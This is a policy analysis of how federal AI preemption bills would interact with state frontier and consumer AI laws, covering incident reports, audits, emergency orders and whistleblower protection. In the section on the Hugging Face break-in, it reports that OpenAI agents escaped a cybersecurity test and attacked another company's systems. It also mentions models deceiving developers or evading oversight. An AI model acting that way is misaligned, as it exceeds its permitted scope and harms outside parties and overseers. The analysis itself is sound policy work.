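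**California's automated decision rules** are regulations under the state's general consumer privacy act. Bullock expects the June draft to preempt some of them, but Trahan's office includes consumer privacy among the general laws that the draft preserves. A court would again have to decide how to describe the rules, because the act is general but these rules are about automated technology. Any rule that applies while a company trains a system on personal data would be at risk, while rules on notifying people when a business uses the system would be safer. Assessments that a business must complete before launch are the hardest to classify, because the draft defines development to include evaluating, before deployment, whether a model meets "applicable safety or capability thresholds". The FRONTIER Act would not affect these rules, because they are about privacy rather than catastrophe. Ball's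 draft could preempt a rule requiring developers to disclose an assessment, but it does not cover most privacy duties.

Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act regulates chatbot operators, and lawyers disagree about whether a federal statute would preempt laws like it. In *US Federal*, DLA Piper expects the June draft to leave companion-bot laws unaffected because the draft exempts what happens after deployment. Bullock thinks such laws might be preempted, since operators may realistically be able to comply only by training or fine-tuning the model. The Future of Privacy Forum would find a law easier to save from preemption if it governs how companies offer chatbots to the public than if it requires them to change how they train, test or design the model.

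A judge using Bullock's test would need engineering evidence on whether filters and instructions to the model were enough to meet Idaho's requirements. If they were, the state would be regulating use; otherwise, it would be regulating development. The answer could change as the technology does, and it could differ between companies. The maker of an app built on somebody else's model may be unable to retrain it, while a laboratory with its own chatbot can. The same sentence of Idaho law might then bind the app's maker but not the laboratory.

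The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this. Its exemption for the protection of minors has no condition about duties on developers, unlike its exemption for deployers, so it appears to save even a rule that forces retraining. Rules that protect adults would survive because they are outside the three subjects, unless they required developers to report safety incidents to the state. Ball's draft is the least favourable to Idaho because it has no exemption for minors and includes mental health among its subjects.

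The FRONTIER Act is clearer in most of these cases because it mainly describes the duties that states may not impose. The June draft describes a stage in a model's lifecycle, so courts would have to decide which duties belong to that stage.

### Can better drafting fix the problem?

#### A named list

Congress could name the state statutes it wants to displace. Trahan's office already names the three state frontier laws in its summary of the FRONTIER Act. Naming them in the statute would settle whether "new" covers existing laws. If the list were exclusive, Colorado and Idaho would also know their laws were safe from preemption. Bullock believes most AI safety advocates and some other opponents would support the June draft, or stop opposing it, if it clearly preempted only state frontier laws and future laws like them.

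But an exclusive list covers only laws that exist. California could repeal its frontier law and reenact the same duties under another number, and another state could pass its own version. To cover those laws, Congress would have to add a category such as "substantially similar" laws, which courts would have to interpret. Courts would at least have three statutes to compare a new law with, so a list combined with a narrow category would be clearer than either of the House texts.

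#### Preempting only what Congress enacts

Congress could instead bar states only from imposing duties that the federal act imposes. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act this way, saying it matches preemption to "the governance functions the Act occupies". The text comes close, but its bar on state incident reporting is broader than the federal duty to report critical safety incidents. Congress could close this gap by using the defined term "critical safety incident" in both places.

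Another mismatch, in the U.S. House of Representatives text, could favour the states. The preemption clause refers to any "AI model", but the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model. A state law on dangerous models trained with less computing power might therefore escape the bar on disclosure and audit rules. A court could instead decide that the broad words "AI model" were deliberate and apply the bar to such a law. Congress could settle this by protecting a developer from a state duty only if the developer owes the corresponding federal one. Small developers would then, oddly, face state rules from which the largest laboratories were exempt.

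Someone would still have to decide when a state duty is the same as a federal one. The federal audit of a large developer mainly checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework. A state might require an outside body to test the model itself. If those count as different duties, developers will face a mix of federal and state audits. If they count as the same duty, the federal audit will displace the state one, even though it is less demanding.

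#### Savings clauses

A savings clause works best when it names a subject, as the FRONTIER Act does with the protection of minors. It works less well when it depends on a phrase such as "generally applicable" or when a condition narrows it. The FRONTIER Act, for example, saves state laws on the use of AI only if they do not regulate model development. A state law that fails this condition is preempted only if it also falls within one of the Act's three preempted subjects. Still, a company could cite the condition as evidence that Congress meant to keep states from regulating model development at all.

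Implied preemption is the other weakness. In *Geier*, the airbag case, the Court found that a lawsuit obstructed federal policy despite the savings clause. The FRONTIER Act's list of protected laws begins with "Nothing in this section", so the list limits only Section 9. A developer could argue that a state law interferes with some other part of the act, such as the emergency orders. Ball's draft is more careful, because it also says that "Nothing in this Act" affects a state's power to enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. Congress could go further and state that the act displaces no state law except as Section 9 provides.

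#### A federal floor

A federal floor like the one in Trahan's November rewrite would make the line between building and using AI matter less, because states could keep stricter rules for both. A court or agency would instead have to decide which law is "more protective", which could be hard. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, New York and Illinois require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. California's deadline is weaker than a federal deadline of 72 hours, but California protects whistleblowers, which the July version of the FRONTIER Act does not.

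A judge who compared the two laws as a whole would have to weigh faster reporting against stronger whistleblower protections, with no obvious legal standard for doing so. Comparing them duty by duty would be more workable. Under that approach, California would lose its 15-day deadline but keep its whistleblower protections. But developers would then have to follow the strictest version of each duty, taken from several statutes, and would lose much of the uniformity they want from a federal law.

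Even on a single duty, it can be hard to tell which law is stricter. New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, while the FRONTIER Act allows up to $1 million per violation for each day. The federal maximum for one continuing violation would pass $3 million on the fourth day, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws do not clearly cap penalties for a continuing violation by the day. Which law is stricter would therefore depend on how long the violation lasted and how a court counted it. Disclosure duties raise a different problem. A state that required developers to publish more detail about dangerous capabilities would inform the public better but might also help someone misuse the model, so it is debatable whether its law would be more protective.

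If Congress does not say who decides whether a state law is preempted, courts will decide. A developer would sue the state, or raise preemption as a defence when the state sued, and courts in different parts of the country might disagree for years. An agency could give a single answer sooner. But the Commerce Department, the obvious candidate, would gain the power to set aside state safety laws, and its view might change with each administration. Bullock notes that the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

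Congress could limit that power by requiring the agency to compare laws duty by duty, to uphold the state's version when the comparison is unclear, and to defend its decision in court. The real estate closing law is only a partial model, because it protects stricter state laws but doesn't settle how to treat a state law that is better on one duty and worse on another.

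## Would federal frontier rules control the risk better than the state rules they replace?

On paper, the FRONTIER Act is stricter than the state frontier laws on most of the duties they share. It would also let the federal government stop a dangerous release, a power none of the state laws provides. But most of its advantages depend on how well the Commerce Department carries it out, and states could no longer strengthen their own rules on the three subjects it preempts. Ball's draft would add much less to what the states already require.

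### How the duties compare

California's law, SB 53, is the oldest. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its start date as 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced much of the act's text with California's but kept several of New York's own provisions, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports. Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other two laws apart from its audit provisions.

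| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Ball's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Audit duty not yet in force in July 2026 | Not enacted | Not enacted; frameworks and yearly audits due a year after enactment |
| Who must publish a framework | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Developers that spent at least $1 billion on frontier research over 36 months | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations, over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
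| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Publish | Publish and follow, with federal minimum requirements |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | No duty to report | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Compulsory | Optional | Compulsory, with licensed assessors for the largest developers |
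| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | Civil penalties through the FTC | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
| Power to write rules | Very narrow | Some | None expressly | FTC, on details | Commerce, on frameworks, assessors and procedures |
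| Power to stop a release | None | None | None | None | Emergency orders |

The laws differ on which incidents developers must report, as well as on deadlines. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's weights, the developer would have to tell the federal government within 72 hours but might never have to tell California. For an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California and the FRONTIER Act both set a 24-hour deadline. New York does too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

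The federal definition of catastrophic risk is also wider. In California, a model's help with a weapon counts only if the weapon is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The FRONTIER Act adds help with a cyber weapon, so it would cover a model that helped human hackers build one.

The FRONTIER Act and California's law would differ on which companies need a framework. A company that has trained a frontier model, has $300 million in yearly revenue and has spent $2 billion on AI over three years would need one under the FRONTIER Act but not in California. A frontier developer with $600 million in revenue and $500 million in AI spending over the same period would need one only in California. Safe Superintelligence, Ball's example in Hyperdimensional of a laboratory with no products, may not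 have enough revenue to need a framework under either law, whereas Ball's test is based only on spending.

Federal coverage could also become outdated. The U.S. House text requires the under secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when setting thresholds. Those advances let developers build equally capable models with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but the under secretary may only raise it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027, and it may recommend changes in either direction.

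SB 53 lists ten things a framework must describe, and the FRONTIER Act copies most of them. The federal bill has no separate item on how a developer applies safeguards after finding a dangerous capability, or on how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. Federal minimum requirements could restore both, because the bill defines a framework as protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risk. The federal bill is stricter on redactions. California lets a developer redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why and keeps the full text for five years. The FRONTIER Act would also require the developer to send the full text to the under secretary.

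California's rule on honesty is broader than the FRONTIER Act's. It bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, unless the developer acted reasonably and in good faith. The Act's main ban covers only knowing falsehoods in the report that accompanies a new model. But California's law sets civil penalties only for large developers, so it has none for a smaller frontier developer that illegally hides an incident. The federal penalties would apply to every frontier developer.

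Neither federal proposal protects whistleblowers, and according to CSIS, New York's law doesn't either. California protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority, even if the company has broken no law. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show only that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. The FRONTIER Act would leave this protection in place but wouldn't protect employees in states without such a law. That weakens the federal incident rules, because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that the company failed to report an incident.

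### What could a federal regulator add?

Bullock's case for a federal law rests largely on rulemaking, an agency's power to add binding detail to a statute. He was writing about the June draft, but much of his argument also applies to the FRONTIER Act. California's law, SB 53, specifies which matters a framework must cover but not how much a developer must write about each. Bullock's example is xAI, which complies by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices in cursory, general terms. He sees no realistic way for California to demand more.

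New York might be able to control the risk itself. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) includes a section on rulemaking authority, and National Law Review reports that the law creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Bullock doubts, for practical and constitutional reasons, that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department could.

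Bullock's other main example is audits. SB 315 requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and to follow generally accepted standards, but it gives no agency express power to define either. The developer also pays the auditor. He therefore expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble, restrained only by the uncertain prospect of lawsuits. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum requirements for their work and revoke the licences of those who approve everything.

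The FRONTIER Act would create such a system for the largest developers. An assessor would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to make the recommended changes. That gives assessors a good reason to find fault. The yearly audits in the bill's middle tier are closer to the Illinois system, because the bill holds auditors to "generally accepted auditing approaches" and, again, "demonstrated competence". Bullock's objection to the Illinois audits largely applies to this tier too, despite the ban on payment by result. The tier would include some companies that the June draft required to hire a licensed organization.

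The FRONTIER Act also gives the government less control over disclosures than the June draft did. That draft let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for both safety frameworks and reports on individual models. Under the Act, the minimum requirements apply to frameworks, while for other documents the under secretary may prescribe "approaches, formats, and procedures". A thin report on a new model might still satisfy the rules. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office itself describes the rulemaking authority as narrow.

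Bullock argues that AI could have extremely serious national security consequences within ten years, and possibly within two, and that the country might then need far more demanding regulation than it has now. He thinks the federal government would almost certainly have to carry out that regulation, because the states lack the resources and the constitutional role. An agency cannot acquire the necessary expertise in a few months, so he wants Congress to start building it now.

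This is a persuasive case for a federal regulator but a weaker one for preemption, because officials in Washington would gain much the same experience if California and Illinois kept their own laws. Congress could also pass the FRONTIER Act without building much capacity. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The FRONTIER Act authorises no specific sum for the new under secretary's work, and its fees on developers are meant to cover only the cost of registering them.

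### What if the Commerce Department is unwilling?

A commerce secretary who doubted the risks could do very little under the FRONTIER Act and still not openly break it. The under secretary, whom the secretary appoints, must issue rules on frameworks and assessors within 180 days, but the bill sets no deadline for licensing the first assessor. If the department licensed nobody, the largest developers' duty to hire an assessor would never begin, and states would still be unable to create new audit duties. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the market for assessors to take years to develop even if the department is willing, while the bar on state laws would apply at once.

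The gap for incident reports would be shorter. Developers would submit them through a federal channel that the under secretary has 180 days to set up. If the bar covers existing state laws, as the sponsors intend, developers might have nowhere to send routine incident reports for up to six months. They would still have to tell law enforcement about imminent danger to life. Congress could close both gaps by delaying each part of the bar until the corresponding federal duty is in operation.

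State attorneys general are meant to make up for weak federal enforcement, since those who opt in could sue developers themselves. But they would opt in under regulations that the under secretary may but need not write. A hostile department could argue that no state can opt in until those regulations exist.

Bullock accepts that the Commerce Department might do a poor job at first, but he thinks the legal powers would still be useful because further evidence of danger could make officials more willing to use them, as Mythos did. This is a good argument for emergency orders, which no state could replace. It is less convincing for audits, because a federal system that went unused would have displaced a state system that was at least operating.

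An assessor's findings would also have limited force. Bullock criticised the June draft because a developer could hire an auditor, open its files and then ignore the recommendations. The FRONTIER Act only partly fixes this. The government could fine a very large developer for refusing access, failing to respond to a report or misrepresenting its response, but no provision directly requires the developer to follow the assessor's recommendations. The under secretary would learn if the assessor considered the response inadequate. The secretary could then restrict the model only if the risk was both catastrophic and imminent, so a developer could keep ignoring a serious danger that was not yet imminent.

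The under secretary might be able to solve this by issuing a rule. A large developer must comply with its own framework, so the minimum requirements could include a commitment to act on an assessor's findings. But a court might not accept such a rule. Bullock notes that judges have recently been sceptical of agencies that read their powers broadly, and he would prefer Congress to write the enforcement power into the statute.

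Carson also objects that AI companies would still decide for themselves whether the benefits of a dangerous model justify releasing it. That is true, but it is also true under the state laws. The FRONTIER Act at least adds the emergency order, which comes with a hearing and a route to court. Anthropic got neither when the administration used export controls against its Fable 5 model in June 2026.

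The weakness of the emergency order is that it could come too late. A developer is allowed to wait until the day of release to publish its report on a new model, so the government might not learn of a dangerous capability until the public already has access. If the developer has released the weights for anyone to download, an order could not recall the copies.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. This comparison of the laws assumes that the agents ran on a frontier model, nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

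SB 53 was in force at the time but may not have required a report. Two of its four kinds of critical safety incident require death or bodily injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which seems to mean harm on the scale of the law's thresholds. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer, which the FRONTIER Act defines in the same way. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it, but that exception probably doesn't cover a test of hacking skills.

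OpenAI's duty to report under California law therefore depends on whether the agents deceived it or merely found a weakness in the test environment. If they deceived it, OpenAI had 15 days to report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If they didn't, it probably didn't have to report the incident. Large developers also send the office summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, so it might still have learned something from those.

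The New York and Illinois laws also generally require actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so the same question would arise under them, with a 72-hour deadline. Under the Illinois law, an auditor might also have examined OpenAI's safeguards later. Under Ball's draft, OpenAI would have had to do only what it promised in its own framework.

The FRONTIER Act, if fully in operation, would probably have required OpenAI to report the incident. The act lists "loss of control" as a critical safety incident without defining it or requiring an injury, and agents that leave a test environment and attack another company fit the phrase's ordinary meaning. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report from when it had reason to believe its agents were responsible. The under secretary could then have ordered a new assessment of the company. If OpenAI's licensed assessor concluded that an earlier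 favourable finding no longer held, it would have had a week to report that.

An emergency order would have been harder to justify, because a break-in that did little harm doesn't establish an imminent catastrophic risk. It may still be evidence that the same agents could do much worse elsewhere.

The federal bill does better in this example mainly because of how it defines an incident. California could match that definition by deleting the words about death and bodily injury from its own, but the FRONTIER Act would probably bar the change as a new duty to report incidents. Neither law would have required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face, though Hugging Face could have reported the incident to the government itself, since both let members of the public do so. Neither sets a standard for containing agents during a test, though the federal minimum requirements for frameworks might eventually include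 one.

### What would a ceiling cost in future state laws?

State frontier laws have become stricter quickly. A 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. That date was meant to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators then removed the audit requirement. New York added a shorter reporting deadline and required large developers to file information about their ownership. Less than nine months after Newsom signed SB 53, the Illinois legislature passed an audit requirement like the one California had dropped.

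State legislators have also considered regulating the organizations that check AI developers. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that Virginia considered licensing verification organizations but settled for a study in 2026.

The most demanding state proposals have so far failed, but Bullock expects states to pass stronger laws from 2027 to 2029, as AI's risks become harder to deny. He thinks the June draft would do more harm by blocking those laws than by overriding existing ones. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state might then need more legislation.

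A ceiling blocks only the state laws within its scope. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state could apparently still require developers to be able to shut a model down, or forbid the release of models that fail a safety standard, because such rules don't concern disclosure, outside assessment or incident reports. Developers would probably argue that such laws interfere with the federal emergency orders. States would clearly lose the chance to write better audit, disclosure and reporting rules.

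The length of the ceiling also matters. Suppose the states have a 30% chance each year of passing one stronger frontier law, which takes effect the next year and stays in force. A three-year ceiling would make no difference in its first year, because the law could not have taken effect yet. Without the ceiling, the law would have a 30% chance of being in force in the second year and a 51% chance in the third, because the chance of two years passing without it is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The ceiling therefore removes an expected 0.30 + 0.51 = 0.81 years of the stronger law. A ten-year ceiling removes 6.76.

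To break even, the federal law has to provide at least that much value beyond the existing state laws while the ceiling lasts. Over three years it must add 0.81 ÷ 3, or 27%, of the stronger law's yearly value. Over ten years it must add 68%. For a yearly chance p and a ceiling of T years, the expected loss is T − (1 − (1 − p)^T) ÷ p. The result depends heavily on p, which nobody knows:

| Yearly chance of a stronger state law | Expected loss, three-year ceiling | Break-even gain per year | Expected loss, ten-year ceiling | Break-even gain per year |
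|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.29 years | 10% | 3.49 years | 35% |
| 30% | 0.81 years | 27% | 6.76 years | 68% |
| 50% | 1.25 years | 42% | 8.00 years | 80% |

A federal floor has no downside in this model, because a stronger state law could take effect alongside it. The longer a federal ceiling lasts, the closer the required gain comes to the full yearly value of the law that the states would have passed, so a permanent ceiling is the worst case.

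Several simplifications in the model could change its result. It counts losses only until the ceiling ends, which makes short ceilings look better than they are. If states could not even adopt laws during a three-year ceiling, they would start again three years late, and the expected loss would eventually approach three years. The model also gives every year equal weight, although a stronger law would be worth more later if the risks grow. And it assumes that the states would pass only one such law, that courts would uphold it, and that the ceiling would cover it.

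The model leaves out other factors that favour the federal side. Congress might strengthen its own law while the ceiling was in force, and companies would save the cost of following several sets of rules. Under a floor, states might also lose interest in legislating once federal rules existed.

Ball's draft would have trouble reaching even the three-year figure of 27%, because it adds little to what California already requires. The FRONTIER Act could plausibly reach 27% if the Commerce Department carried it out well. It adds emergency orders and a better definition of incidents, and its licensed assessments would supply part of what a stronger state law might have required. But as introduced, the Act's ceiling has no end date, so the ten-year figure of 68% is the fairer test. To reach that, Congress or the department would probably have to keep improving the federal rules as AI changed. Bullock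 feared that the June draft might lock in a framework that was good for 2026 but inadequate later.

A sunset on preemption reduces that danger if the federal duties remain in force afterward, as they would in Ball's draft. The June draft set the same expiry date for preemption and the main federal rules, so Congress could not have let states regulate again without also losing those rules.

A federal floor would leave developers with some duplicate duties, but states can reduce those without giving up their laws. SB 53 already allows this for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and a developer could then comply with both by filing a single report with the federal government. If the federal rule later fell below that standard, the office would have to withdraw the designation,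 and the developer would have to report to California again.

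## Would losing state consumer AI laws weaken control of advanced AI?

Giving up state consumer AI laws would weaken protection against catastrophe only slightly, because these laws barely address the dangers that frontier laws cover. The loss would be greater if harm to individuals counts too, although the laws the states would give up have a weak record so far. Both conclusions depend on which duties the deal overrides. Ball's draft would override only duties on developers, while a deal based on the White House's March framework could also override duties on employers, landlords and lenders.

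### If catastrophic risk is the only concern

Whether a consumer AI law applies depends on how someone uses a model, whatever its capabilities. A laboratory could train a model that can help design a virus, use it only for its own research, and have no obligations under Colorado's consumer AI law. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't making decisions about consumers either, so a law like Colorado's would not have applied to them.

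#### Did Colorado put the frontier laws at risk?

Consumer laws might have made frontier laws less secure. Colorado's 2024 Act never took effect, yet Bullock wrote in late 2025 that it had generated considerable support for broad federal preemption. He offers no evidence, but his claim fits with Trump's executive order, which names no state law except Colorado's. People who want to override every state AI law, including California's frontier law, can cite a burdensome law on hiring software as a reason. If preemption gains support this way, giving up the consumer laws might protect the frontier laws.

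Events since then make that unlikely. Colorado repealed the most burdensome parts of its Act in May 2026, but seven weeks later the FTC still used the state as its main example. The White House had already fought Utah's frontier bill, which had nothing to do with discrimination, and its March framework is harsher on laws about developing AI than on laws about using it. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, also reports that large AI companies asked the administration for preemption and lobbied for the 2025 moratorium. She thinks they mainly wanted less scrutiny and more freedom to release products. Colorado's Act probably helped the campaign for preemption, but the frontier laws would have been a target anyway.

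Overriding the consumer laws could also hurt the companies. Bullock warns that if states can't respond while AI's risks become visible, political pressure may build for much heavier regulation later. In Hyperdimensional, Ball suspects that state legislators are so keen to regulate AI partly because legal barriers stopped them from regulating social media. If he is right, barring states from regulating four subjects wouldn't remove the demand for new laws. Someone who worries only about catastrophe might not mind heavier regulation later, if it came in time to prevent one.

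#### Documents and tests

Some consumer AI laws place duties on developers, and these duties are the most likely to have some value for safety. Colorado's original law would have required developers to document training data and bias tests, and a smaller duty replaces that requirement. Neither had applied to anyone by the end of November 2026, so there is no evidence of their effects.

California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish summaries of their training data since the start of 2026. Legislators justified the summaries partly as a way to help Californians make informed purchases. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how frontier developers responded. OpenAI posted a short, general description. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube. Anthropic gave the most detail and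 tried to cover every item in the statute. Shen and colleagues judged that none of the documents was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to change how the companies train their models.

The law is partly responsible for the vagueness. Before passing the bill, lawmakers weakened the requirement from "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary", and they added no enforcement provisions. Outsiders can't verify most of the claims by prompting the finished model.

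The required disclosures also have little to do with catastrophe. They include the sources and approximate size of the datasets and whether the data includes personal or copyrighted material. A developer could disclose all of this without saying whether its model can help someone make a weapon. So AB 2013 affected frontier developers, but there is no sign that it made their models safer. This record should discourage supporters of the trade too, since the federal duties they would get in return also consist of disclosure.

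#### How models treat their users

A law that makes developers control how their models behave towards users might also improve their control of the models in general, because the techniques overlap. A laboratory that trains a chatbot not to advise a suicidal teenager on methods can use much the same training to make it refuse questions about nerve agents. Colorado's original duty to take reasonable care against discrimination and Idaho's chatbot law might have created some pressure of this kind. But Colorado's duty never took effect, and nobody seems to have shown that Idaho's law changed a frontier model.

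OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT in February 2026, and it says newer models are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention. By then, several families had sued the company over users' deaths. Those lawsuits are at least as likely to have prompted the removal as any state AI law, and OpenAI may just have been replacing an old product.

#### Records of failures

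Colorado's 2024 Act required developers to send officials discrimination reports, which might over time have shown how AI systems fail in real use. The state repealed that requirement before any report was due, and companies will only have to keep their own records.

The most detailed public accounts of dangerous chatbot behaviour have come from lawsuits and journalists. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, published his conversations with ChatGPT as part of their case against OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Lawsuits can also uncover what a company knew, because plaintiffs can demand its internal documents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a memo opposing the 2025 moratorium, warned that people would lose access to these documents if Congress blocked their suits. Ball's draft would preserve that access.

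#### Harms nobody foresaw

Alvarez argues that states can respond quickly to new harms and test different rules that Congress can later copy. She concedes that few state AI laws had taken effect by November 2025. The existing laws also give officials little basis for acting on an unforeseen danger. Colorado's original duty of care, for instance, covered only "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of discrimination. The bigger loss from the trade would be states' ability to write new laws for developers on the preempted subjects. Of these limits, only the ban on disclosure mandates matters much for catastrophic risk, and it threatens frontier laws more than consumer laws.

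State experiments have taught one lesson useful for frontier safety, which is that auditors need guaranteed access. New York City requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of some hiring software, but the auditors usually can't see the vendor's training data or the inner workings of its system. An audit of a frontier developer would have the same weakness if the law didn't guarantee access. Legislators have already learned this and will still know it if Congress overrides the city's law.

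#### Would the common law be enough?

Ball relies on the common law to compensate people for "realized harms" and doesn't claim it is enough for catastrophic risk. But under his draft, the common law would remain the main source of legal pressure on a developer whose published framework was poor.

Lawsuits provide too little pressure when the possible damage is far greater than the company could pay. Suppose a laboratory is worth $100 billion and its model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year. The company can lose no more than everything it has, so its expected liability is at most $100 million a year. A safety measure that cost $1 billion a year and removed the risk would be worth ten times its price to the public, but it would cost the company at least ten times what it saved in liability. (The owners would have other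 reasons to avoid a disaster, including a wish to survive it.)

Victims would also have to prove that the developer was legally responsible. In the Raine case, OpenAI denied the allegations and argued that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. A developer could make that argument more easily if a terrorist had used its model to build a weapon. If a disease killed thousands of people, their families might never learn that a model had helped to create it.

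The common law could still help before a catastrophe by establishing what developers must do about dangerous users. Victims of one of Canada's deadliest mass shootings and other plaintiffs have raised this question in a federal court in California. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, reports that OpenAI told the court in November that it should not share psychotherapists' duty to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats. If courts imposed such a duty, it might also apply to a user planning a biological attack. This possible benefit doesn't depend on any consumer AI law, so the trade would leave it intact as long as Congress preserved the common law.

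The limits of lawsuits are a good reason to have frontier rules that apply before a model causes harm. Consumer AI laws contain no such rules on catastrophic risk, so the limits of lawsuits give little reason to keep those laws.

### If harm to individuals also counts

Haykel describes an Illinois law that bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate or from using zip codes as a proxy for race and other protected traits. Ball's draft would leave that law in place, but a broader trade could override laws like it. The loss of protection is hard to estimate because many consumer AI laws are new, and those that have taken effect may not work well.

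#### The record of New York City's hiring law

The best-studied law is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain software to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test it every year for racial and sex bias, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The law places duties only on employers and employment agencies, so the evidence on it is limited to consumer harm and doesn't cover how frontier developers behave.

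About five months after the law took effect, 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers for the study *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

These figures don't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions, and two companies with the same product can reach different answers. An employer without a published audit might not use such software. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law.

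Employers also have a reason to stay silent. Wright and colleagues calculate that the fines are at most $547,500 a year, while an audit that revealed bias might lead to a much more expensive discrimination case.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use applicant tracking software, which often includes automated tools. The city has no public collection of audits, and some companies replaced the previous year's audit at the same web address.

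The audits can make a tool look fairer than it is. They report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a possible problem. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so women's impact ratio is 0.84. The audit may leave out another 20 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women the tool rejected, the true rate for women would be 42 out of 120, or 35%, and the ratio would fall to 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide ratios below 0.8.

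Enforcement was poor as well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with questions about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible agency. The agency had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32 companies. The agency has agreed to most of the recommended changes, so enforcement may improve.

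None of this work measured whether the law reduced discrimination, and Wright and colleagues think there is too little information to know. Job applicants would lose little at first if a law that works this badly were preempted, but they would lose more if the city or a state could otherwise have fixed it.

One possible fix is to require software vendors to give employers and auditors the information they need. Colorado's law does something similar for deployers, but Ball's draft would probably override that requirement.

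#### Can injured people sue instead?

People who say a chatbot harmed them can already sue, and in October 2026 many did. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three suits against OpenAI, with claims including product liability, negligence and wrongful death. One is about Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. His family's lawyers say ChatGPT convinced him that death was freedom.

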